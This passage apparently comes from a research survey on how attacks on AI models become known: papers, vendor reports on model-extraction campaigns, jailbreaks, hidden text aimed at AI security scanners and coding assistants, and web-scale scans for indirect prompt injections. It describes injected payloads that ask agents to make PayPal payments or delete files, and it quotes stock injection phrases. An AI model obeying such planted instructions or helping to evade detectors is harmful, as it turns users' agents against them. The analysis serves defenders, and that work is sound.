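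Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* makes the same complaint about newer AI systems, describing research as largely confined to the lab, where researchers mostly test systems they have built themselves. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its description agrees with the count of 88 papers.

### Review, preprints and embargoes

Conference schedules add a delay that is easier to estimate. If a conference has one submission deadline a year, a result finished on a random day waits six months on average before anyone can review it. With three evenly spaced deadlines, the average wait is two months. Review and the wait for the conference itself add more time.

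A preprint avoids most of this, but the time it saves varies widely:

| Work | Preprint | Conference | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 29 December 2022 | SaTML, 8 February 2023 | 41 days |
| Grosse and colleagues | November 2023 | USENIX Security, August 2024 | about 9 months |
| Yuan and colleagues | April 2024 | ACM Web Conference, May 2024 | about 1 month |

These figures cover only the last stage. Yuan and colleagues used evasive pages from July 2022, so even their preprint came about 21 months after the attacks. Most of that time went on tasks such as designing the study, recruiting participants and analysing more than 7,000 answers, rather than on waiting for a conference.

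In machine learning, a preprint can show that a defence fails before the paper proposing it is presented at a conference. Submissions for the 2018 ICLR conference closed in late October 2017, and the conference opened on 30 April 2018. In February 2018, researchers posted *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted and broke seven of them. Those seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, and the researchers found ways round that. A defender who waited for the conference would have learned of the defences after most of them had been broken.

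Preprints come out sooner, but without peer review. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that reviewers also miss mistakes, and recommend publishing code so that others can find them. About half of the 88 papers have published code.

Researchers who find a flaw in a product may also observe a disclosure embargo, telling the vendor first and keeping the flaw private while it prepares a fix. If they tell the vendor on the day they submit a paper, wait 90 days before making the flaw public, and present the paper 180 days after submission, the embargo delays a preprint by three months but doesn't delay the reviewed version.

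Embargoes probably don't explain much of the lag between real attacks and academic papers. They matter mainly for attacks on someone's product, and only about 18 of the 88 papers, a fifth, experimented on real systems. An embargo can delay a paper on a researcher's own discovery, but it makes little sense once attackers are openly using a technique, because secrecy then keeps only defenders uninformed.

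### The demand for new and strong results

Conference reviewers want new results, and blurring a logo to evade a phishing detector is not new. In a December talk, Apruzzese (2022) said that real attackers weigh costs against benefits. If 100,000 messages cost almost nothing to send, a phisher might be content with a method that works 3% of the time, because 3,000 messages would get through, but a reviewer would probably consider the method a failure.

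Eykholt and colleagues report that reviewers judge defences more strictly than attacks. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand every known attack and to look safe against future ones, and often reject it on suspicion alone, but they accept attack papers that explain only vaguely how someone would carry out the attack. This favours new attacks on new kinds of model over careful reports of old attacks that still work.

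The evidence for this cause is indirect, since nobody seems to have counted the papers on crude attacks that conferences rejected or that researchers never wrote. Some do get published. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) praises work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that began with a common spammer's trick, misspelling the words that a filter looks for. The phishing study of July 2022 also passed review, as part of a larger argument. Papers on crude attacks apparently need real data or a broader point to be published, and lack of access to such data is again an obstacle.

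### Research that came before the attackers

For some techniques, research comes first. Modern research on adversarial examples began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that by February 2021 researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues still couldn't find an incident in which an attacker had used gradients. On the public record, research on this technique was more than eight years ahead of criminal use. An unrecorded attack could shorten that lead, but only one from 2013 or earlier would eliminate it.

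The same seems to hold for attacks that copy a model through queries and then use the copy to prepare an evasion. Eykholt and colleagues discuss four cases of evasion from MITRE ATLAS. In two of them, somebody trained a copy of a security product's model and used it to find inputs that got past the original. Security researchers did this to Proofpoint's email filter, after finding that Proofpoint put its model's scores in email headers, and Kaspersky's own staff did it to Kaspersky's malware detector. In the third case, researchers found source code and passwords that the face recognition company Clearview AI had left exposed and that a criminal could have used.

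Only the fourth case involved criminals. In 2018, two fraudsters deceived a Chinese face recognition system used for tax. They animated photographs with a deepfake app and fed the result into a phone they had modified to bypass its camera. Their shell company then issued fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues call the attack on the system closer to brute force than to a sophisticated attack.

Early research gives defenders time. For example, companies could learn that the seven broken ICLR defences were weak before relying on them. Apruzzese and colleagues also accept this argument, because nobody can rule out that capable attackers will turn to deployed models, and a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail suddenly.

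Publication can also help attackers. Eykholt and colleagues ran their attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library that criminals can also download and that generates an adversarial input with one command. Criminals get a preprint on the same day as defenders, who may need months to build and test a fix.

How much a published paper helps attackers depends on the kind of model. If Berlin is right about malware, a paper provides the easy part of the attack, and the criminal still has to do the difficult engineering. An attack on a chatbot may need little engineering, because it is often just text that a reader can copy from the paper. So far there is little direct evidence that attackers use papers, and MITRE evidently knows of no attacker who searched published research for weaknesses. Phishers also have little reason to study gradient-based methods while blurring a logo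 still gets past detectors. If detectors could handle blurred logos, published methods would become more attractive to phishers.

### Latency attacks

Research on latency attacks, in which an input makes a model work much longer than usual, may currently be ahead of attackers. The model's answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) surveys this research across object detectors, chatbots, AI agents and other systems.

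Many of these attacks work by making some step inside the system handle far more items than it normally would. An object detector, for instance, proposes many boxes that might contain an object, then compares them to remove duplicates. In common versions, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes can mean about a hundred times as many comparisons. A pattern that makes the detector propose thousands of objects that aren't there can slow it badly. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and one harmless-looking prompt has reportedly made such a model produce tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of words).

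Most of these studies measure how much an attack slows the model, which doesn't establish whether the service fails. Suppose a car must process each camera frame within 100 milliseconds and normally takes 60. An attack makes the step that compares boxes take eight times as long. If that step normally takes 5 milliseconds, the frame now takes 95 and is still on time. If it normally takes 15, the frame takes 165 and is late. Even then, the result depends on what the car does with a late frame. It may brake, use another sensor or carry on with old information.

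Gu and colleagues add that a limit on the length of answers may cut the attack short, that delays may build up from one request to the next, and that customers who share the same hardware may suffer from an attack on someone else. Depending on these conditions, a tenfold slowdown can be harmless in one product and disastrous in another. The laboratory figures can also be too low, because most researchers report the inputs they found that used the most resources, without proving that no worse ones exist. Some report milliseconds and others energy or tokens, so it is often impossible to tell which of two attacks is worse.

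Defenders can still use this research before anyone has documented much damage. Gu and colleagues recommend limiting the input to a computationally heavy step. Limiting its output is less useful, because a detector that reports at most 100 objects has already compared the thousands of boxes it then discards. An engineer can check for this mistake without knowing whether any attacker has tried to exploit it.

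### What a paper can establish

A good experiment establishes that an attack works against a particular model under stated conditions, which are often the most useful part for a defender. Eykholt and colleagues examine a 2023 paper on an attack in which a hospital employee looks up a patient's records without permission and makes other requests to hide it from a detector. When the employee knew the entire access log, the attack concealed the forbidden request 77% of the time, and the covering requests always escaped notice. With partial knowledge, these rates fell to 70% and 25%.

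Even with partial knowledge, the attacker knew 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 requests, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The attacker also needed access to the detector itself, which hospitals don't normally give to doctors or nurses. A member of the IT staff might have that access, but could perhaps bypass the detector altogether. Even if the experiment is entirely correct, few hospital employees could carry out the attack it describes.

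An attack's success also depends on what the defender does. Eykholt and colleagues added a simple monitor to their image classifier that raised an alarm when a new query closely resembled one of the last 50. When the model had already been trained to resist attacks, the monitor caught 87 of 100 attempts that used the method relying only on the model's answers. An attacker who suspected the monitor could send harmless pictures between the attack queries, but this would take many more queries. A success rate from a test without monitoring doesn't apply to a service that has it, and neither the success rate nor the detection rate measures how often anyone attempts an attack.

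A technique's success rate, however high, cannot show that criminals use it. The phishing study could show that people were blurring logos in July 2022, but only because a company had kept the pages and agreed to share them. For most deployed models, the provider holds the equivalent records and decides what to publish from them.

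## Reports from model providers and security companies

Companies that run models for others have records that outside researchers lack, and some publish part of what they find. Security companies publish similar reports about attacks on their customers. Both can describe real attacks within weeks or months, but they choose which attacks to describe, and readers usually can't check the reports.

### What a provider can see

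A provider can look up the account, payment method and network address behind a query, along with the model's answer. A forum thread about a jailbreak usually gives the wording that worked. The provider's log also contains the failed attempts, perhaps 200 versions that the model refused, which show how the attacker arrived at that wording.

Comparing accounts often reveals more than reading single prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate example of a prompt used to copy the company's model, Claude. In it, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which a real analyst might also ask. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Suppose a provider investigates only accounts that send more than 1,000 prompts a day. Someone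 who spreads 100,000 daily prompts evenly over 400 accounts would send 250 from each and avoid investigation. A search for accounts that share a payment card and a prompt template could find all 400.

Providers can't see some attacks. When a model is openly published, people can run it on their own computers, where the provider can't see what they do with it. If a software company builds a product on a provider's model, the provider may see only that company's account and not the person typing. Resellers can also hide who is using a model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it describes proxy services that resell access there. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used to copy the model with unrelated customers' requests. Criminals also sell access through pools of stolen credentials, according to *Google warnt*, an article in the German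 trade magazine IT-Administrator about Google's November 2026 threat report. The queries from one account may therefore come from its owner and several strangers.

A security company instead sees the programs and files on its customers' machines. It can catch malware that starts an AI assistant, but it can't see a stranger querying a model from elsewhere. Google has both kinds of information. IT-Administrator lists the sources of the November report as investigations of break-ins, the tracking of known groups and data from Google's own platforms.

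### From suspicious traffic to a public report

Anthropic starts an investigation by detecting suspicious accounts with classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting", which looks for characteristic patterns in how accounts behave. Investigators then link the accounts. In the traffic that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company DeepSeek, accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if someone were distributing work among them.

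Working out who controls the accounts is a separate and harder task. Anthropic used network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (information that accompanies a query, such as its time and origin). For another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For a third, MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

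The provider can then ban the accounts, make its answers less useful for copying, or keep watching. A ban stops those accounts, but the attacker then knows that the provider has noticed. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could follow the campaign from data collection to product launch. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

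Publication comes much later than detection. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on 12 February and covers the last quarter of 2025, so an attack that Google noticed then became public between 43 and 134 days later. The edition published on 8 September, two editions later, covers the second quarter of 2026, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese news article. Its lag was therefore 70 to 160 days. Google says its systems recognised one of the attacks in the February report "in real time". If so, Google's own defences had almost no delay, while other defenders waited weeks or months.

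These lags apply only to the attacks that Google chose to publish. Google and Anthropic don't say how many investigations they left out. A large campaign by a well-known rival is more likely to appear in a report than a small one by an unknown attacker.

### The extraction campaigns of 2026

Providers usually call model extraction "distillation". Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, so the technique itself is legitimate. Providers object when others distill their models without permission. Researchers had studied extraction for years before the providers reported it on this scale.

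| Published | Campaign | Reported size | Reported accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | no separate figure |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges | hundreds |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | no separate figure |
| Google, February 2026 | Unnamed, aimed at Gemini's reasoning | over 100,000 prompts | no figure |
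| Google, September 2026 | Unnamed, the largest campaigns | over 100 million prompts | thousands |

Anthropic counts about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns, an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, but the campaigns differed widely. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. MiniMax was responsible for almost four fifths of all the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%.

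The three companies were each trying to copy only some of Claude's abilities, mainly coding, using software tools and reasoning through tasks of several steps. Users of the DeepSeek accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which can serve as training data, and to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades to train a model by trial and error, rewarding it for answers that score well. They also asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that would pass censorship.

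The campaign in Google's February report had a similar aim. Google's Gemini model normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attackers told Gemini which language to use in its "thinking content", apparently to obtain the full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it "lowered the risk" and protected the internal reasoning, but does not say how many of the 100,000 prompts got a useful answer before then.

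*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September extraction campaigns against Google's models were a regular occurrence. Some exceeded 100 million prompts and covered text, images, audio and video. The attackers sent their queries through proxies and used both stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts. The figure is a thousand times the one from February, but the difference doesn't measure how much extraction grew, because Google presented the earlier campaign as a case study, without saying that it was the largest, while the later figure describes the largest campaigns.

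Google says it has blocked accounts and made stolen answers less useful. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* quotes the November report on "real-time defenses" that degrade the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers. The quoted passage doesn't explain how the defenses work or how Google measured their effect on models it doesn't own. The magazine suggests that the same effort may explain why tools that track search rankings have been receiving false results, but it says Google has not confirmed this.

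The latest news is also the least certain. On 3 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) summarised a report by The Information, which cited two people familiar with Google DeepMind's internal discussions. Google was reportedly banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. The site labels the story a rumour.

### How far the accusations can be checked

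Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI has made accusations similar to Anthropic's, but gives no separate count of accounts or queries for OpenAI. The figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts are Anthropic's alone. In February, Google blamed private firms around the world and researchers without naming any companies, so its total could include academics who broke the terms of service for a study.

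Anthropic says it has high confidence in each attribution, and that in some cases other companies, which it doesn't name, had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also withheld the exact prompts, the addresses, the names of the proxy services, and each campaign's start and end dates. Without the start dates, outsiders can't work out how long the copying went on before Anthropic noticed.

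Anthropic's post is its own account of records that only it holds, and it includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. On the published description, extraction is the more likely explanation, at least for MiniMax, though an accused company might say that its staff were only comparing Claude with their own model. Fifty tests of 3,000 questions each would produce the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek. But the requests for written-out reasoning and for grades fit training better, and the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax would be a very large comparison.

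Anthropic also uses the post to defend US limits on the export of advanced chips to China. It disputes the view that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories proves these limits don't work, arguing that the progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that extraction on this scale itself needs advanced chips. Testing how much the progress depends on extraction would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to one trained without them, since the number of exchanges doesn't measure their effect. Anthropic reports no such experiment.

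Anthropic alleged that the copying breached its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is a separate question from whether it was illegal. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation that the companies "violated corporate law", although the same article quotes Anthropic's actual wording.

### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions in Google's reports

Most of Google's threat reports concern crimes committed with models, but a few findings are about attacks on the models themselves. In February, Google said that in 2025 it had seen no "direct attacks" on the most advanced models by the state-backed and propaganda groups it tracks. That claim depends on a narrow definition, because the same report describes an attempted jailbreak, which is an attack on the model. APT31, a group based in China, posed as a security researcher so that Gemini would help it look for weaknesses in American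 targets.

Google's terminology also varies between reports. In May 2026, Google described false personas of this kind as "persona-driven jailbreaking, a simple form of prompt injection". Under the definitions used here, they are jailbreaks but not prompt injection.

Jailbreaks also have a market. The February report describes Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having its own model but which relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Someone who finds a working jailbreak can therefore sell access to the jailbroken model without publishing the prompt, and defenders who search forums for the prompt won't find it.

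The September report has a clearer example of an attack on a defender's model. A criminal group called TeamPCP hid text in the comments of malicious JavaScript code, which don't affect the program but will be read by an AI security scanner. According to Mitchell, the aim was to make the scanner fail or skip the analysis. ITmedia reports that the text was extreme enough to trigger the scanning model's safety rules, so the model might refuse to continue. The scanner's developer can respond by treating a refusal as a warning sign rather than a clean result. Neither article gives a success rate.

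TeamPCP also planted configuration files that led AI coding assistants to run its scripts. IT-Administrator recounts a related case from the November report, in which a group probably linked to North Korea changed a settings file in the code of cryptocurrency companies so that starting the assistant Claude Code downloaded a hidden program. By this account, the application acted on the file when it started, so the attackers didn't need to manipulate the model. The remedy is to control who can change such files, and a detector that scans prompts would probably not help.

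Mandiant, Google's incident response company, writes in the introduction to its AI risk report that attacks are moving from direct chat prompts to indirect prompt injection and tampering with AI supply chains (Mandiant, 2026). The introduction gives no count to support this. The report also draws on offensive testing, in which Mandiant's staff play the attacker, so some of the change could come from what clients ask them to test.

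### What CrowdStrike counted at 90 organisations

The security company CrowdStrike said in its 2026 Global Threat Report that criminals had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The prompts generated commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks*. The figure counts organisations, so one criminal who reached 90 companies through a single piece of software would produce the same number as 90 criminals working separately.

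Whether these were prompt injections depends on how the prompts reached the tools. They were if, for example, a coding assistant picked them up from a web page. But if malware already running on a developer's computer starts the assistant and types in a request to find passwords, the assistant does what its apparent user asks, as its maker intended. The attacker has misused the tool without overriding the application developer's instructions.

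A similar attack happened in August 2025, when criminals put malware into versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malware used AI assistants on the victims' computers to search for credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. These targets closely match CrowdStrike's description, although ITPro doesn't name the incident. If Nx accounts for most of the 90 organisations, the figure mainly measures the spread of one piece of malware. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, says attackers injected prompts that "generated unauthorized commands", which fits either case. The figure is therefore evidence that criminals use their victims' AI tools, but it shouldn't be quoted as a count of prompt injections as defined here.

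The count of 90 organisations is also given without the total number at which CrowdStrike could observe AI tools. It would be 9% of 1,000 organisations but 0.3% of 30,000, and a company deciding how much to spend on the problem would want to know which is closer.

In CrowdStrike's other example, which is closer to the definition, attackers hid prompt text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts incoming mail. CrowdStrike's researchers said that such techniques had not proved consistently effective at scale.

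Press coverage adds errors of its own. ITPro says in one place that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% and in another that the use of AI by state-sponsored hackers rose by 89%, which are different claims. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* refers to the group that Google calls UNC6418 as UNC6148. A defender who searched for the incorrect label would miss Google's findings about the group.

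### The case for withholding details

Providers have reasonable grounds for secrecy. If Anthropic published the exact timing pattern that links accounts, the next attacker trying to copy its models would vary the timing. Sample prompts may contain customers' private information, especially when a proxy service mixes copying with ordinary requests. A victim may also stop cooperating with investigators if it expects to appear in a report. Google therefore offers only "a broad view", which it hopes will raise awareness among organisations that run their own models.

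This argument is strong for detection rules that are still in use, but weaker for details that would tell an attacker very little, such as the total number of accounts a provider checked or the month a campaign began. Providers could also show samples to outside researchers in confidence. The company behind the phishing detector in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* did something similar when it shared pages its detector could not classify with confidence, and the resulting paper counted each trick without publishing a usable attack.

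Commercial interests make an outside check more important. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the November report, also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini against the attacks described. The reports' web pages invite readers to request a demonstration of Google's threat intelligence service. A company that sells protection has more reason to publish alarming cases than reassuring ones, though this does not make the findings false.

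Vendor reports can also understate attacks, because providers may prefer not to reveal that someone got past their defences and because they miss attacks that their detectors fail to recognise. Sophos concedes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can directly show. It was writing about crimes committed with AI, but the same limitation applies to attacks on models. Vendor reports are therefore good evidence that a technique is in use, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

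Even a report without indicators can help a smaller provider. Google expects extraction to spread from the leading laboratories to other companies that open their models to customers, and advises those companies to monitor queries for it. Anthropic found that copiers most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and has tightened its checks on all of these. A company with a free programme for students could review its own sign-ups based on that finding alone.

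### Private exchange between companies

Some of the information left out of public reports reaches other companies. Anthropic says it is sharing technical indicators of extraction with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Simple indicators are more useful against extraction than against jailbreaks, because someone copying a model needs accounts, payment methods and connections for millions of queries, and a proxy service may use the same ones with several providers. If one laboratory shares the details of 50 payment cards, another can search its own accounts for them the same day. The benefit may not last long, because these services replace banned accounts with new ones.

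The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. MITRE started a wider scheme in October 2024, in which companies can report AI incidents and participants receive anonymised accounts of them. Banking and other industries have long had centres for sharing information about ordinary security threats, and in July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI.

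Outsiders can't tell how well these sharing arrangements work, because the members don't publish what they exchange or how quickly. The arrangements may shorten the delay considerably for a large laboratory but do nothing for an online shop that runs its own support bot. They also make publication dates a less reliable guide to when defenders learned of an attack. Several laboratories may have known since June about an attack that first appears in a September report.

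### Incident reports required by law

Laws in the European Union and two US states require some companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models.

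| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Waits for the high-risk rules, now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
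| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These deadlines are much shorter than the months between Google's observations and its reports. However, the laws define incidents by the harm done, and most attacks on models do too little harm to qualify. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, some cases of lost control or deception by a model, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the theft leads to death or injury. Copying a model through queries doesn't require access to its weights, so a campaign like MiniMax's would probably not be reportable there. Under the EU's voluntary code, providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is debatable whether millions of queries from fraudulent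 accounts amount to one.

In the invented CV case, the screening system would be high-risk under EU law because it helps decide who gets a job. Its provider would have to report an incident that broke rules protecting fundamental rights, for example if the manipulation led to discrimination. An applicant merely moving up the shortlist would probably not trigger this duty, and the duty won't apply to such systems until December 2027.

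Reports to the authorities are also slow to reach other defenders. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Even if a developer reports an incident within 15 days, other companies might wait up to a year for a summary that leaves out the details they need to build a detector.

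## Scans of the web, collected prompts and decoy systems

People without access to a provider's logs can still observe some attacks. They can search an archive of the web for planted instructions, collect the jailbreaks that users post online, or run a fake model server and record what strangers send it. Outsiders can often repeat this work, unlike the work behind most company reports.

### Google's scan of the public web

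In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software first picked out pages with familiar injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its intent and by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were needed because most pages with these phrases were harmless, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

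Many of the injections Google found were pranks, such as hidden text telling assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked AI summarisers to add useful context for readers, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google labelled two categories malicious, data theft and destruction. It found only a few attempts at data theft. The destructive injections were meant to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, so most attackers on the open web had apparently not yet adopted them.

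Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* called this a "sharp uptick", but Google didn't publish the number of cases in either month. Chance alone could explain a rise from 25 to 33, since independent events at that rate typically vary by five or six from month to month, but it couldn't explain a rise from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also doesn't say whether it corrected for the size of the snapshots. If February's had a third more pages than November's, it would contain about a third more injections even if they had become no more common.

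### The absolute counts

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild: An Empirical Study*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) counted injections in the October 2025 snapshot, taken a month before Google's starting point. They searched about half of it, 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections. These were on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). More than half of the matches were false alarms, so a count without human review would have been more than twice as high.

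Another 3,312 injections came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The table shows the aims of all 15,387 injections. Some have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim of the planted text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
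| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The first row includes 157 injections meant to make an AI system run a harmful command, such as deleting a database. Adding the 13 attempts to steal data gives at most 170 injections that resemble the cases Google called malicious. A 32% rise from 170 would be 54 more cases, which could all come from a single website. One wording in the collection, a request for a story, appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts.

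Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others had published on the site, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in users' comments. Much of what these scans find therefore reflects a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their text. A company whose AI reads the web may still want to block such instructions, but it shouldn't treat all 12,000 injections as criminal attacks.

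Khodayari and colleagues also looked up earlier copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year before the scan, 5,672 already had an injection, so attackers or site owners had put text on those pages at least 18 months before the study came out. The comparison can't show how fast the practice grew, because it leaves out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025.

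### Ten suspicious sites and a scam advertisement

In the same week as Google's report, the security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search for four phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes the ten sites it found, whose domains OffSeq later passed on as indicators. One page told AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another directed donations to a payment link, and a third was written to make a coding assistant delete what looked like a backup folder.

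Other cases seem less serious. One page contained a request for a poem about corn, and another contained instructions to credit its author and repeat the word "cows". Sewani classifies a further page as an attempt to steal an access key, but its hidden text also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the answer to a hacking puzzle, so the page's author may only have wanted to stop people from solving one with AI. Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint searched, so the ten sites don't show how common such pages are.

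Sewani argues that wording shared between sites suggests "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found that reuse is common, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all injections, but people copying a joke from the same blog would produce the same pattern. About 1,000 of the 2,042 hosts in the Khodayari collection shared one template, and almost exactly as many used one unusual field in their servers' replies. The simplest explanation is that a single operator or a piece of server software added the same text to all of those hosts. Shared payment accounts would be better evidence of an organised group than shared wording.

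Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found evidence of a determined attacker. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam advertisement for "military" glasses that Unit 42 had first reported in December. Hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement, apparently to fool an AI system that reviews advertisements. One page contained 24 separate injection attempts, some of which the attacker had labelled by method. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in use.

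### What a search for phrases misses

The scammers used invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, encoded text and sentences split between parts of the page. Some of the text appeared only after a script ran in the reader's browser. Searching stored pages for familiar phrases would miss most of these, so scans find crude attacks more easily than sophisticated ones. Google found little sophistication among attackers partly because of its method, and it acknowledges that its filter could miss unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues likewise report that 99% of injections contain an instruction to abandon the current task, but they designed many of their search phrases to find this instruction.

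Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has seen injections on social media and plans a separate study. Emails and private documents never enter the archive, so a scan of it would miss an instruction sent directly to a company's email assistant. A website can also recognise AI agents and show the planted text only to them.

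### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the planted instructions on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page containing each instruction, and supplied the page in four forms: plain text, its HTML code, the server's complete reply and a structured snapshot of the page as displayed. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Plain text was the riskiest form, at 3.9% overall and 8% for small models. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

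Some of the low rates are misleading. When the input was HTML or a complete server reply, between a fifth and a quarter of the runs failed because the input was too long for some models, and those failures don't show that the models resisted the attack. Plain text omits the header fields of a server's reply, which contained about half of the injections in the whole collection, so some instructions probably never reached the model in that form. In six runs, the model warned about the injection but followed it anyway.

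An agent that can send email or make payments might behave differently from a model writing a summary. Its developer may have added protections, but a single successful attack could do much more harm than a spoiled summary. Neither the scans nor these tests measure how often planted text has affected a real user.

### Prompts collected from forums

The best-known collection of jailbreaks is now mainly of historical interest. *"Do Anything Now"*, a 2023 preprint by Shen and colleagues that appeared at a conference in 2024, describes 15,140 prompts gathered from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (9%) were jailbreaks. The title refers to a family of prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Five of the jailbreaks succeeded in about 95% of tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of the five had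 been online for more than 240 days, so public knowledge of a jailbreak evidently didn't lead quickly to an effective defence.

A collection of prompts found online records when somebody posted each prompt, which may be long after its first use. It misses prompts shared in private groups, and services such as Xanthorox have a reason to keep theirs secret. The number of copies online also doesn't show how many people tried a prompt.

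More recent collections include text that people have aimed at AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues found that 43% of the planted instructions they collected used language typical of jailbreaks. In 2026, Unit 42 still found "do anything now" characters in planted text, more than three years after the earliest prompts in Shen's collection. Attackers are thus reusing an old method, first used against chatbots, on systems that read web pages.

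Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. This goes beyond the isolated experiments that Google described in April, but it is not evidence that the tools have harmed anyone. Anyone selling such a tool also has a reason to exaggerate what it can do.

### Decoy model servers

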